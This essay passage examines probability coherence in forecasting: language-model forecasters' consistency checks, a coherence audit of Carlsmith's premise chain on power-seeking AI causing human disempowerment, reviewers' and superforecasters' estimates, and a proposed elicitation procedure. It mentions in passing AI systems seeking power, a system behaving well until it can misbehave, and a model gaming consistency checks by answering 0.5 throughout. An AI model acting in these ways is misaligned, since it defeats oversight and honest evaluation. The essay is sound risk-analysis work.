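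In the turtle experiments, very strong weighting made groups of 100 less accurate than groups of 25. Four of the 2,858 people had answered 0.5 to everything, and the formula treated them as perfectly coherent. At that rate, a random group of 25 has about a 3% chance of including such a person, and a group of 100 about 13%. A larger panel normally reduces the influence of a bad judge, but strong coherence weighting can let that judge's answers determine the group's estimate. The analyst can remove people who gave the same answer throughout, although Collins and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A moderate β, such as 5 or 10, limits the damage, and so does a coherence check that an uninformed judge can't pass by accident.

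It is uncertain how far these gains would carry over to other questions, because most of the evidence is about general knowledge, statistical puzzles and events that people could check soon afterwards. Collins and colleagues expect both of their reasons to apply to forecasting, since a forecaster needs to know what is driving events and to combine that knowledge properly. They mention the encouraging finding that the top 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were also more coherent than the others.

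For a question about the next fifty years, though, the panel may have nobody like the student who knows about Armstrong. A judge with coherent answers of 0 and 1 would more likely be overconfident than well informed. Coherence could still show who has combined his own beliefs carefully, but I expect it to be less useful than in these experiments, and it is hard to see how an analyst could measure how much less. She should therefore report the equally weighted average beside the weighted one and, if they differ greatly, find out which judges are causing the difference.

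### Language models as judges

A language model can answer hundreds of related questions, each in a fresh session, so it cannot use arithmetic to make its answers agree, as some judges do. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, tested whether the consistency of such answers predicts their accuracy, and whether enforcing consistency improves accuracy.

The researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a model had written from news articles. All the events were decided between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. From these questions they built sets of related questions for ten checks, with 500 sets per check for most models, and asked each forecaster the questions separately.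 They then compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score on the original questions.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The joint event is within the range the separate events allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
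| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were less accurate. Inconsistency is measured here by a trader's guaranteed profit. The checks with conditional questions predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. The correlation for the complement check had opposite signs on the two sets, which fits the check's poor record with human judges. With so few forecasters, though, a correlation of 0.2 or −0.3 could easily be due to chance.

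Part of the relationship exists because better models are better at both tasks. To see how much a general measure of ability would predict, the researchers also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a standard test of college-level knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, a little below those for all ten checks together. Consistency therefore seems to add something, but not much. Because the comparison is between forecasters, it may help an analyst choose a model, but not decide which of that model's answers to trust.

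Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, failed the complement check on 58% of the pairs from the forecasting sites and 52% of those from the news. A failure is a conflict at least as large as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

To test whether enforcing consistency helps, the researchers built a forecaster that corrects its own answers. For each question, it generates a related one, gets the model's answers to both, and replaces them with the consistent answers a trader would use to make the largest guaranteed profit. For an event and its complement, this means averaging the log-odds of the event's direct probability and the probability implied by its complement. If a model gave the power-cut judge's answers of 0.20 and 0.85, the direct probability of 0.20 and the implied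 0.15 would become 0.174. The researchers ran the forecaster on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with up to four rounds of correction.

The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the procedure used, and more so with more rounds. They did not reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy. The researchers could afford to test only a few versions, mostly with a single check each, and none with the conditional check that had best predicted accuracy.

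This is consistent with the theorem about the nearest coherent set, because the theorem's guarantee covers the total score over all the related answers, and the researchers scored only the answer to the original question. A correction would still help on average if the two answers had separate random errors, since averaging would cancel some of them. The lack of a reliable gain suggests that the model's mistakes were mostly shared by both wordings, as when every answer about the power cut leaves out the old transformer.

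A model can also become consistent without learning anything. If it answers 0.5 to every question, it passes both the complement check and the check on two wordings. The researchers warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn such tricks, and suggest using many different checks, including some chosen because the model is likely to fail them. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, so that it will be possible to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years as well as over one summer.

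## Checking published estimates of AI catastrophe for coherence

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe are a hard test for these methods. Nobody can score the estimates against outcomes yet, and some come as a premise chain, a series of claims that a judge assesses one at a time, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Its six premises break down the worry that by 2070 people will build AI systems that seek power, lose control of them, and never get it back.

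| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
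| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives to build them are weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

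In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The report still gives the six original figures, so a reader who multiplies them gets about half the risk he believed in a year later. At least one of the six must have changed. Raising any one of the first, second, fourth or sixth premises to certainty would still leave the product below 10%. If only one figure changed, it was the third or the fifth, which rose from 40% to at least 78%.

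### Carlsmith's own cross-checks

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises. He gives a 65% probability that the systems are possible, 35% that aligning them (getting them not to seek power in unintended ways) is much harder than the alternative, and 20% that the misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. The 35% was 40% in the long version. He lowered it because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives, and he thinks dangerous systems would look less attractive without them.

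These figures multiply to 4.6%. Every future in which all six premises are true is also one in which these three are true, so the short version describes the broader event and should be at least as probable as the long one, but it comes out half a point lower. If he had said 23% for the last step instead of 20%, the conflict would disappear. It is tiny compared with the uncertainty he describes, but it is a real inconsistency, even though he says he tried to make his figures consistent.

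He also rewrote both versions in positive terms, so that the premises describe how things could go well. Each new figure is 100% minus the original, so the positive version reaches 95% by subtraction and, like other complement checks, reveals very little.

### The reviewers' figures

The six figures cannot be incoherent with one another. The first splits all futures into two groups, the second splits one of those groups, and so on, so any six numbers between 0 and 1 fit some probability distribution. To test a premise chain for coherence, the analyst also needs the judge's direct estimate of the overall probability of the final outcome.

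Open Philanthropy invited a dozen people to review a draft of the report, and a public spreadsheet lists each reviewer's probabilities for the premises beside an overall figure. According to the column heading, the overall figure is not necessarily calculated from the premises. Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall figure |
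|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
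| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |

Eight of the nine overall figures match the product of the reviewer's premise probabilities, apart from rounding. People who judged the outcome separately would not match their own multiplication this closely, so the overall figures are almost certainly the products themselves. Lifland wrote out the multiplication in his review. Ben Garfinkel, in the discussion under *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, confirmed that his 0.4% was the figure his premises implied. He was surprised by how small it was and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". His figures in the spreadsheet agree perfectly, although he had noticed that the product was roughly a fifth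 of what he expected.

The matches are therefore no evidence that the reviewers were coherent. They resemble the answers of a judge who estimates the probability of a power cut, then picks probabilities for its causes that add up to that estimate.

Even if the agreement were genuine, it would not show which estimate to believe. Thorstad's answers are coherent, yet his estimate is more than a million times lower than Lifland's. Most of the difference comes from two steps, his 0.1% for alignment being much harder and his 0.5% for disempowerment. He has since defended part of his case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), which argues that the worry depends on a strong form of the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes that form. Settling the disagreement requires arguments about AI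 systems.

### Kokotajlo's 65%

The probabilities Daniel Kokotajlo assigned to the premises imply 43.5%, but his overall figure is 65%. The two could be coherent if the 65% covers a broader event. Lifland, for instance, coherently gave 30% to the six-premise scenario and 35–40% to any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. The spreadsheet's heading, "doom by 2070", is loose enough to include catastrophes in which one or more of the premises are false.

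We can test this reading with Kokotajlo's own figures. In an exchange with another reviewer, Carlsmith points out that almost any such catastrophe involves the systems existing, doing enormous damage and disempowering people. A catastrophe that bypasses a premise would therefore mostly bypass the second, on incentives, or the third, on alignment. Kokotajlo's answers put 25% on futures where the systems are possible but the incentives are not strong, or aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones. Catastrophe would have to follow in 86% of those futures to bring the total from 43.5% to 65%. His last three figures imply that it follows in 84% of the futures where both premises are true. He would therefore have to believe that catastrophe is at least as likely when systems are fairly easy to align as when they are hard to align.

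His own explanation, given in the discussion of the reviews, is simpler. He says his real view is somewhat more pessimistic than his product "for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy", the idea that multiplying many premises gives answers that are too low. If so, the 65% and the 43.5% are estimates of much the same event, and they conflict. He trusted the direct figure and left his probabilities for the premises unchanged. The next section reconciles the seven numbers.

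### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment so that "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, could review the report and make their own estimates. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023. The group figures are the medians of their final forecasts.

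| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall figure | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters are twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith on the first three premises together, and about fifty times more optimistic on the last three. Part of the difference on the last three comes from the sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to people with good forecasting records. He says the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much.

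The group's median overall estimate is about five times the product of its median estimates for the premises. These answers would be incoherent if they came from one person, but medians can conflict even when nobody in the group has made a mistake. For example, if three judges each estimate the chance of an AI disaster and the chance that a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe, the product of their two median estimates can differ from the median of their individual products.

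| | Disaster | Catastrophe, if there is a disaster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Second judge | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Third judge | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Median | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Each judge multiplies correctly. The first thinks disasters are likely but that people will recover from them, and the second thinks they are rare but deadly. The median overall estimate is 1%, but the medians for the two steps multiply to 0.2%, which only the third judge believes. I chose these numbers to reproduce the superforecasters' gap, so they show only that disagreement about which step is unlikely could explain it. If the judges ranked in the same order on every step, from most to least worried, the same judge would supply every median and the gap would vanish.

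The error can also go in the opposite direction, as it does in the reviewers' spreadsheet. The medians of the nine complete rows are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, but the median of the nine products is 3.5%. Most of the reviewers with low estimates strongly doubt one or two steps, but they doubt different ones. Garfinkel's lowest figure is for alignment, Aschenbrenner's is for disempowerment and the anonymous engineer's is for trillion-dollar damage. Taking the median at each step discards each person's strongest doubt, so the product of the medians is nearly three times the typical reviewer's estimate.

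An analyst should therefore test a group's coherence by multiplying each person's answers and then summarising the results, never by multiplying the group's medians. She should also read the reviews, because a spreadsheet may not show what people meant. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, under two definitions of what it means for a system to understand power, and the published sheet averages them. The original data listed another's answer to several questions as 0.01%, when that forecaster had written things like "well below .5%" in the review or given no answer at all. Multiplying six such entries would test the data entry more than the forecaster's coherence.

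Good Judgment's survey added a question about coherence. It mentioned the worry that multiplying the probabilities of many premises biases estimates downward, then asked whether the forecaster's product differed significantly from the probability he would have given directly, and in which direction. This is close to the right question, but it comes too late. A forecaster who has just worked through six premises has to reconstruct a first impression he may never have formed. The wording also reveals which direction people suspect, and someone who wants to look consistent can say that the two figures agree.

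The superforecasters answered further questions that allow a rougher check. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (broadly, AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task), would arrive by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply about 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because the later date allows more time for a catastrophe. They also gave an 80% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would arrive by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The two are compatible if AGI is the more demanding standard, but Carlsmith doubts that the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. These figures are also medians, so a mismatch between them would not have proved that any forecaster was incoherent.

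### Two wordings in a survey of AI researchers

A clearer conflict appears in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked random groups of AI researchers differently worded questions. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that the same outcome would result from human *inability to control* advanced AI systems.

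The second event is a special case of the first, since AI could also cause extinction without a loss of control, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Yet the median for the second event is twice as high.

Each researcher answered only one of these questions, so the conflict is between random groups, as with the Tel Aviv physicians. It also fits the experiments on wording, since "inability to control" gives readers a mechanism to picture and "future AI advances" does not. The Linda problem works in much the same way.

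The twofold difference between the medians exaggerates how much the answers differ, though. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If hardly anyone chooses a number between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the group says 10% or more, even if few people answer differently. The larger 2023 round of the survey, with 2,778 researchers, again produced medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings. The share who gave at least 10% to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the survey asked. The effect is therefore repeatable, and it moves perhaps one respondent in eight across the 10% line. Either median, when quoted as the view of AI researchers, partly reflects the wording of the question.

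### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

The conflict between Kokotajlo's two figures is part of a wider dispute about whether anyone should estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of premises. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this method in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that a person who breaks an argument into n steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each will assign each a probability near 50%, so the result will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the number of premises produced much of it.

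He argues that the later figures should be higher because of what we would learn if the first few premises turned out to be true. The future would then have followed a story that somebody wrote down in advance, which is evidence that whatever drives the story is real and will also drive the next step. The probabilities of later premises should therefore climb towards certainty, but a judge who goes down a list tends to assess each premise without updating on the earlier ones.

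Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises show how much this might matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, the chance of trillion-dollar damage is 90% and the chance of disempowerment is 70%. In a careful world, they are 40% and 10%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the figures Carlsmith gave. But if the damage has happened, the probability that the world is careless rises to 0.45/0.65, or 69%, and the chance of disempowerment rises to 52%. A judge who forgot to update would say 40%, and correcting this would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith may not have made this mistake, but he told Soares that he was thinking about revising the fifth premise to allow for more correlation with the fourth.

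Soares tested the effect on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, chose six figures to the nearest 5% (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%), and got 69%. Some of the drop is legitimate, since the six-premise event is slightly narrower, but much of it may be rounding. If a person is 95% sure of something and splits it into two equal steps, each step should get about 97.5%. If he rounds both to 95%, the product is 90%. A reader commenting on the reviews made the same point, noting that if people never go above 99% out of modesty, adding ten irrelevant premises as safe as "the universe has not collapsed" will cut any estimate by about a tenth.

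Costello and Watts's noise account suggests that the effect should be large when the premises are very likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that their formula for single events also holds for premises, and that people misread 5% of cases. Answers then move towards 50%. A premise with a true probability of 98% gets about 93%, and six of them multiply to 66% when the correct answer is 89%. If the true probabilities are 30%, the same noise makes the product too high by almost half. Correcting for this noise in Carlsmith's figures, which lie on both sides of 50%, changes the total only from 5.1% to 5.6%. The noise therefore gives people like Soares and Kokotajlo a reason to distrust their products, but it explains little of why Carlsmith's is low.

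The reviewers' figures also fit poorly with the strong form of the claim. If people mainly defaulted to about 50% at each step, the products of their estimates would cluster near 1.5%. The nine products range from 0.00002% to 43.5%, and only two lie between 1% and 5%.

Lifland thinks the problem starts with the choice of outcome. Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe could happen, which leads readers to ask whether a particular system will disempower humanity. Lifland would instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which *no* actor deploys such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%, which a reader who pictures a single developer will miss. He argues that some premises may therefore deserve very high probabilities, but that people avoid assigning them because doing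 so feels overconfident. Carlsmith answered that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, including the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one could still ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

Soares makes a related complaint about the positive version in Carlsmith's appendix. There, humanity is safe if *any* of the premises fails, so a reasonably uncertain judge will put survival near 63 in 64. Soares would rather set the argument for catastrophe beside an argument for survival that also needs several things to go right. His example requires at least twenty years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes it seriously. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the probability of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied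 that this depends on whether survival needs all three, and he is right that this is a lot to assume. If humanity still had an even chance with one or more of them missing, the probability of survival would be about 61%.

Carlsmith defends decomposition by arguing that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can also hide how many things have to happen. He adds that a flaw in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do need many conditions. He gave Soares the example of a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who judged that as one vivid story, without separating the parts, would overestimate its probability. Carlsmith thinks an argument naturally divides into a certain number of steps, and that the skill lies in finding those divisions.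 If a common cause such as general incompetence links several premises, he thinks it should become a premise itself. He also thinks at least three claims are unavoidable here, that the systems arrive, that aligning them is a real problem, and that humanity fails to solve it.

The psychological evidence partly supports both sides. People often overestimate the probability of a joint event when they judge it directly, which is a reason to distrust Kokotajlo's 65% as well as his 43.5%. Decomposition corrects for that, but it introduces the errors Soares describes, and its result depends on how many steps the story is divided into.

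The few people who have given both kinds of figure at least all err in one direction.

| | Six premises multiplied | Another figure from the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | About 2%, what he would have predicted |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65%, his overall estimate |
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three premises, and he thinks the truth is higher |

Adding a little probability for scenarios outside the premises does not conflict with the product. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for such scenarios. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter (2021), likewise treated his own product of 3% as a lower bound and raised his estimate to about 4%.

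Three people are a very small sample, and not a random one, because someone whose product matched his expectations had no reason to mention it. Garfinkel gave his direct figure from memory after he had seen the product, and Soares expected a lower number before he picked his six probabilities. Their direct figures may be higher because multiplying the premises leaves something out, or because a whole story is easier to believe than its parts. These numbers fit both explanations, and separating them would require direct estimates that judges wrote down before they saw any premise.

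## A procedure for the premises of an AI catastrophe argument

Most of the published answers could not be checked for coherence because the reviewers seem to have produced their overall figures by multiplying the probabilities they gave the premises. An analyst who runs her own elicitation can avoid this by choosing what to ask and in what order. Researchers have tried most parts of the procedure proposed below, usually on other subjects, but the combination is untested.

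| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the event and the date | Survey answers that change with the wording |
| 2. Ask for a direct estimate | Experiments on the order of questions |
| 3. Ask for each premise, given the earlier ones | Common practice, with known biases |
| 4. Ask about catastrophe by other routes | Carlsmith's and Shah's rough additions to their own products |
| 5. Ask for a second breakdown on another day | Experiments on spacing, and Carlsmith's cross-check of himself |
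| 6. Compute each judge's gaps before averaging | Arithmetic |
| 7. Return the gaps to the judge | Experiments on parts of the process, few of them scored against outcomes |
| 8. Publish the raw and the reconciled figures | The wide spread between methods of reconciling |

### The event and the date

A gap between two answers is little evidence of incoherence if the judge had a different event in mind for each. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently. He considers the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous.

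That makes disempowerment a better target than "existential catastrophe", which Carlsmith defines only loosely. He points out that if the term means any drastic fall in the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would count as an existential catastrophe. His sixth premise also depends on values. Someone who expects AI systems to build a good future on their own may agree that humans will lose power but deny that this is a catastrophe. The analyst can end the chain at the fifth premise and record the judge's view of the sixth separately.

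The analyst still has to define disempowerment. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked about a more clearly defined event, in which AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Anyone could recognise that event, but it leaves out a world in which billions of people live under the control of machines. Some of their other questions come closer, such as whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, including keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The analyst might specify that by 2070 AI systems control most governments and armed forces, and that people have tried and failed for five years to take control back. The five years stand in for "permanently", which nobody could verify in 2070.

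Each premise needs the same deadline. If that deadline is 2070, a judge who expects the first trillion-dollar disaster in the late 2060s has to account for how little time would be left for it to grow.

### The order of the questions

The analyst asks for the direct estimate before mentioning any premises, so that the judge cannot get it by multiplying the premises' probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues also began their interviews by asking for the probability of extinction, and only then asked which events would change it. Some judges will have read Carlsmith's report years ago, and the analyst should note who they are, because their direct estimates may come partly from multiplying probabilities back then.

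She then asks for the probabilities of the five premises, with the direct estimate hidden. For each premise, the judge should imagine learning that the earlier ones have come true, and write a sentence about what else he would then expect. She might ask, "Suppose it is 2060, and misaligned AI systems have caused more than $1 trillion of damage. What would the world have to be like for that to happen?" This prompts him to update on the earlier premises, which people tend to neglect.

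The wording also separates the question of what A would cause from the question of how likely B is once we learn that A happened, which people easily confuse. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that people who ask how likely B is if A happens often want to know what A would *cause*, but a chain of premises needs the answer to the other question. The damage may do nothing to bring about disempowerment, and may even prompt governments to act, but learning of it is still evidence that the world was careless.

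For the fifth premise, the analyst can ask for reasons for and against, and Carlsmith gives both. Serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws or bans, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. On the other hand, AI capabilities could grow too fast for anyone to respond, careful developers could lose business to careless ones, and a system with long-term aims could behave well until it is in a position to misbehave.

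### Routes outside the premises

Unlike the product, the direct estimate also covers catastrophes in which a premise is false. To compare the two, the analyst asks how likely disempowerment would be if a premise failed. Carlsmith gives examples of how this could happen:

- If the first premise is false, systems that fall short of his definition might still seek power.
- If the second is false, someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity.
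- If the third is false, someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, although it did not look attractive.

If the fourth or fifth premise is false, disempowerment has not occurred, so three extra questions are enough.

Carlsmith called his own addition for such cases "especially unprincipled", but his other figures provide a check on it. They imply a 13% probability of futures in which only the incentives are missing, and 31% for those in which the incentives are strong but alignment is not much harder than the alternative. An addition of one or two percentage points implies that between 2% and 5% of these two groups of futures combined end in catastrophe. It is easier for a judge to decide whether he believes that rate than to choose an adjustment directly.

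### A second breakdown

On another day, the analyst divides the same event differently, for example into Carlsmith's three premises. Carlsmith found this cross-check at least somewhat helpful, but he doubted that his reformulations did much to reduce bias, because he was already used to thinking in six premises. A judge who first sees the second version a week later, without seeing his earlier answers, is more likely to answer independently.

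Lifland's question of how humanity could reach a safe state is more useful than Carlsmith's positive versions, because it calls for different thoughts. The analyst can turn it into a partition by asking how likely it is that, by 2070,

- nobody has built such systems;
- people have built them and the systems behave acceptably;
- some systems have sought power and people have contained them;
- humanity has avoided disempowerment in some other way.

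The implied probability of disempowerment is 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. This version probably has its own bias, because support theory predicts that listing the ways to survive will raise their total, which would make the implied probability too low. Half of the judges, chosen at random, could instead get a list of ways humans might lose power.

Suppose a judge directly estimates a 10% chance of disempowerment. He puts the five premises at 80%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 40%. He thinks disempowerment would follow in 1% of futures where the first premise fails, 3% where the second fails and 4% where the third fails. He puts the four ways of avoiding disempowerment at 25%, 30%, 25% and 8%.

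| Route to the answer | Probability of disempowerment by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 10% |
| Product of the five premises | 6.4% |
| Product plus the other routes | 8.4% |
| Remainder after the ways of avoiding it | 12% |

More than half of the gap between the direct estimate and the product arose because they were probabilities of different events. The procedure took thirteen questions, one for the direct estimate and twelve for the premise chain, the extra routes and the second breakdown.

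### Computing and returning the gaps

The analyst calculates these figures for each judge before she summarises the group, since the product of a group's medians can be far from any member's view. McCaslin and colleagues likewise calculated their measure of how informative a question is for each person and then averaged the results. They warn that using the group's average answers instead sometimes gives a quite different result.

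She also needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. Suppose each answer has an independent error of about 0.3 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 57%. An error of that size changes a premise's probability p by a proportion of about 0.3 × (1 − p), so it matters much less for a premise at 98% than for one at 40%. For the judge above, the errors in his five premises and his direct estimate would together typically produce a gap of a factor of 1.5. His 10% and 8.4% differ by a factor of 1.2, so she has no reason to think he has contradicted himself.

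Daniel Kokotajlo gave each premise a probability of 75% or higher. These probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but he gave 65% overall, a discrepancy of a factor of 1.49. Errors of the same size would typically produce a factor of 1.17, so random error is a poor explanation for his answers unless his errors were much larger than assumed.

When she returns a gap with the neutral script, she can show the judge what it would take to close it. To get from 43.5% to 65%, Kokotajlo's six premises would have to average 93% instead of 87%. Changing a single premise couldn't close the gap, because raising any one of them by the required factor of 1.49 would take it above 100%. He would have to change at least two premises, add a good deal of probability for other routes to catastrophe, or lower his direct estimate. He may well have a clear view about which of these changes is right.

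A panel can also exchange reasons. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on AI risks, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method over three rounds in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that in this method experts rate each risk anonymously, see how their peers reasoned, and revise their ratings. In the procedure proposed here, each judge should see his own gaps before his peers' reasons, and the analyst should record his answers at each stage. Otherwise the analyst cannot tell whether the judge changed his probability for a premise because it contradicted his other answers or because everyone else had given a lower number.

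The published record should include each judge's first answers, revised answers, reasons, and any inconsistencies the judge could not resolve. If the analyst reconciles the remaining inconsistencies by calculation, she should name the method, because the choice has large effects on a chain of premises.

### Fitting a chain to a direct estimate

Suppose a judge has given probabilities for k premises, whose product estimates the probability of an event, and has also estimated that probability directly. He is no longer available to reconsider his answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let X be the sum of the logarithms of the premise probabilities, D the logarithm of the direct estimate, and G = D − X the gap between them. The analyst changes the logarithm of each premise probability a little and sets the logarithm of the direct estimate equal to their new sum.

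1. If the premises together move by T, the smallest sum of squared changes comes from moving each by T/k. That costs k × (T/k)² = T²/k.
2. The direct estimate has to cover the rest of the gap, which costs (G − T)².
3. The total, T²/k + (G − T)², is smallest when T/k = G − T, so T = G × k/(k + 1).

The final figure therefore lies k/(k + 1) of the way from the product to the direct estimate on a logarithmic scale, where k is the number of premises. That is halfway with one premise, 75% with three and 86% with six. The direct estimate gets more weight as k grows because the procedure assumes equal errors in all the judgments, and the product contains k of these errors while the direct estimate contains only one.

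When the errors differ, let V be the sum of the variances of the premises and v the variance of the direct estimate, all in logarithms. The premises' share of the gap is then V/(V + v). For example, a judge may have thought for an hour about each premise and given the direct estimate in ten seconds. If the direct estimate's typical error is three times that of a premise, its variance is nine times as large, and the premises' share for a chain of six is 6/(6 + 9), or 40%.

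Errors in the same direction have the opposite effect. If the judge was too modest about every premise, as critics of long chains suspect, the errors add up. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total error for six premises is 21 times that for a single premise, and the share rises to 95%.

### A test on 43.5% and 65%

We can apply the equal-error version to Kokotajlo's seven numbers. The logarithms of 0.435 and 0.65 are −0.831 and −0.431, a gap of 0.400. Raising the first logarithm by six-sevenths of the gap gives −0.488, which is a probability of 61%. The logarithm of each premise rises by a seventh of the gap, which multiplies its probability by 1.059.

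| Premise | His answer | Equal errors in logarithms | Equal errors in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible | 77% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 75% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 95.3% | 91.0% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 95% | 100.6% | 95.3% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 98% | 103.8% | 98.0% |
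| Product | 43.5% | 61.4% | 49.8% |

Two premises now exceed 100%. The analyst could cap them at 100% and spread the rest of the adjustment over the other four, which gives a total of 60.9%. But she would then be reporting that Kokotajlo is certain of two premises to which he gave 95% and 98%.

The fault is in assuming that every premise can be wrong by the same proportion. A premise judged 40% likely could easily be 6% too low, meaning the judge should have said 42.4%, but a premise judged 98% likely cannot be, because the corrected probability would exceed 100%. Measuring errors in log-odds avoids this problem, since any change in log-odds leaves a probability between 0 and 1.

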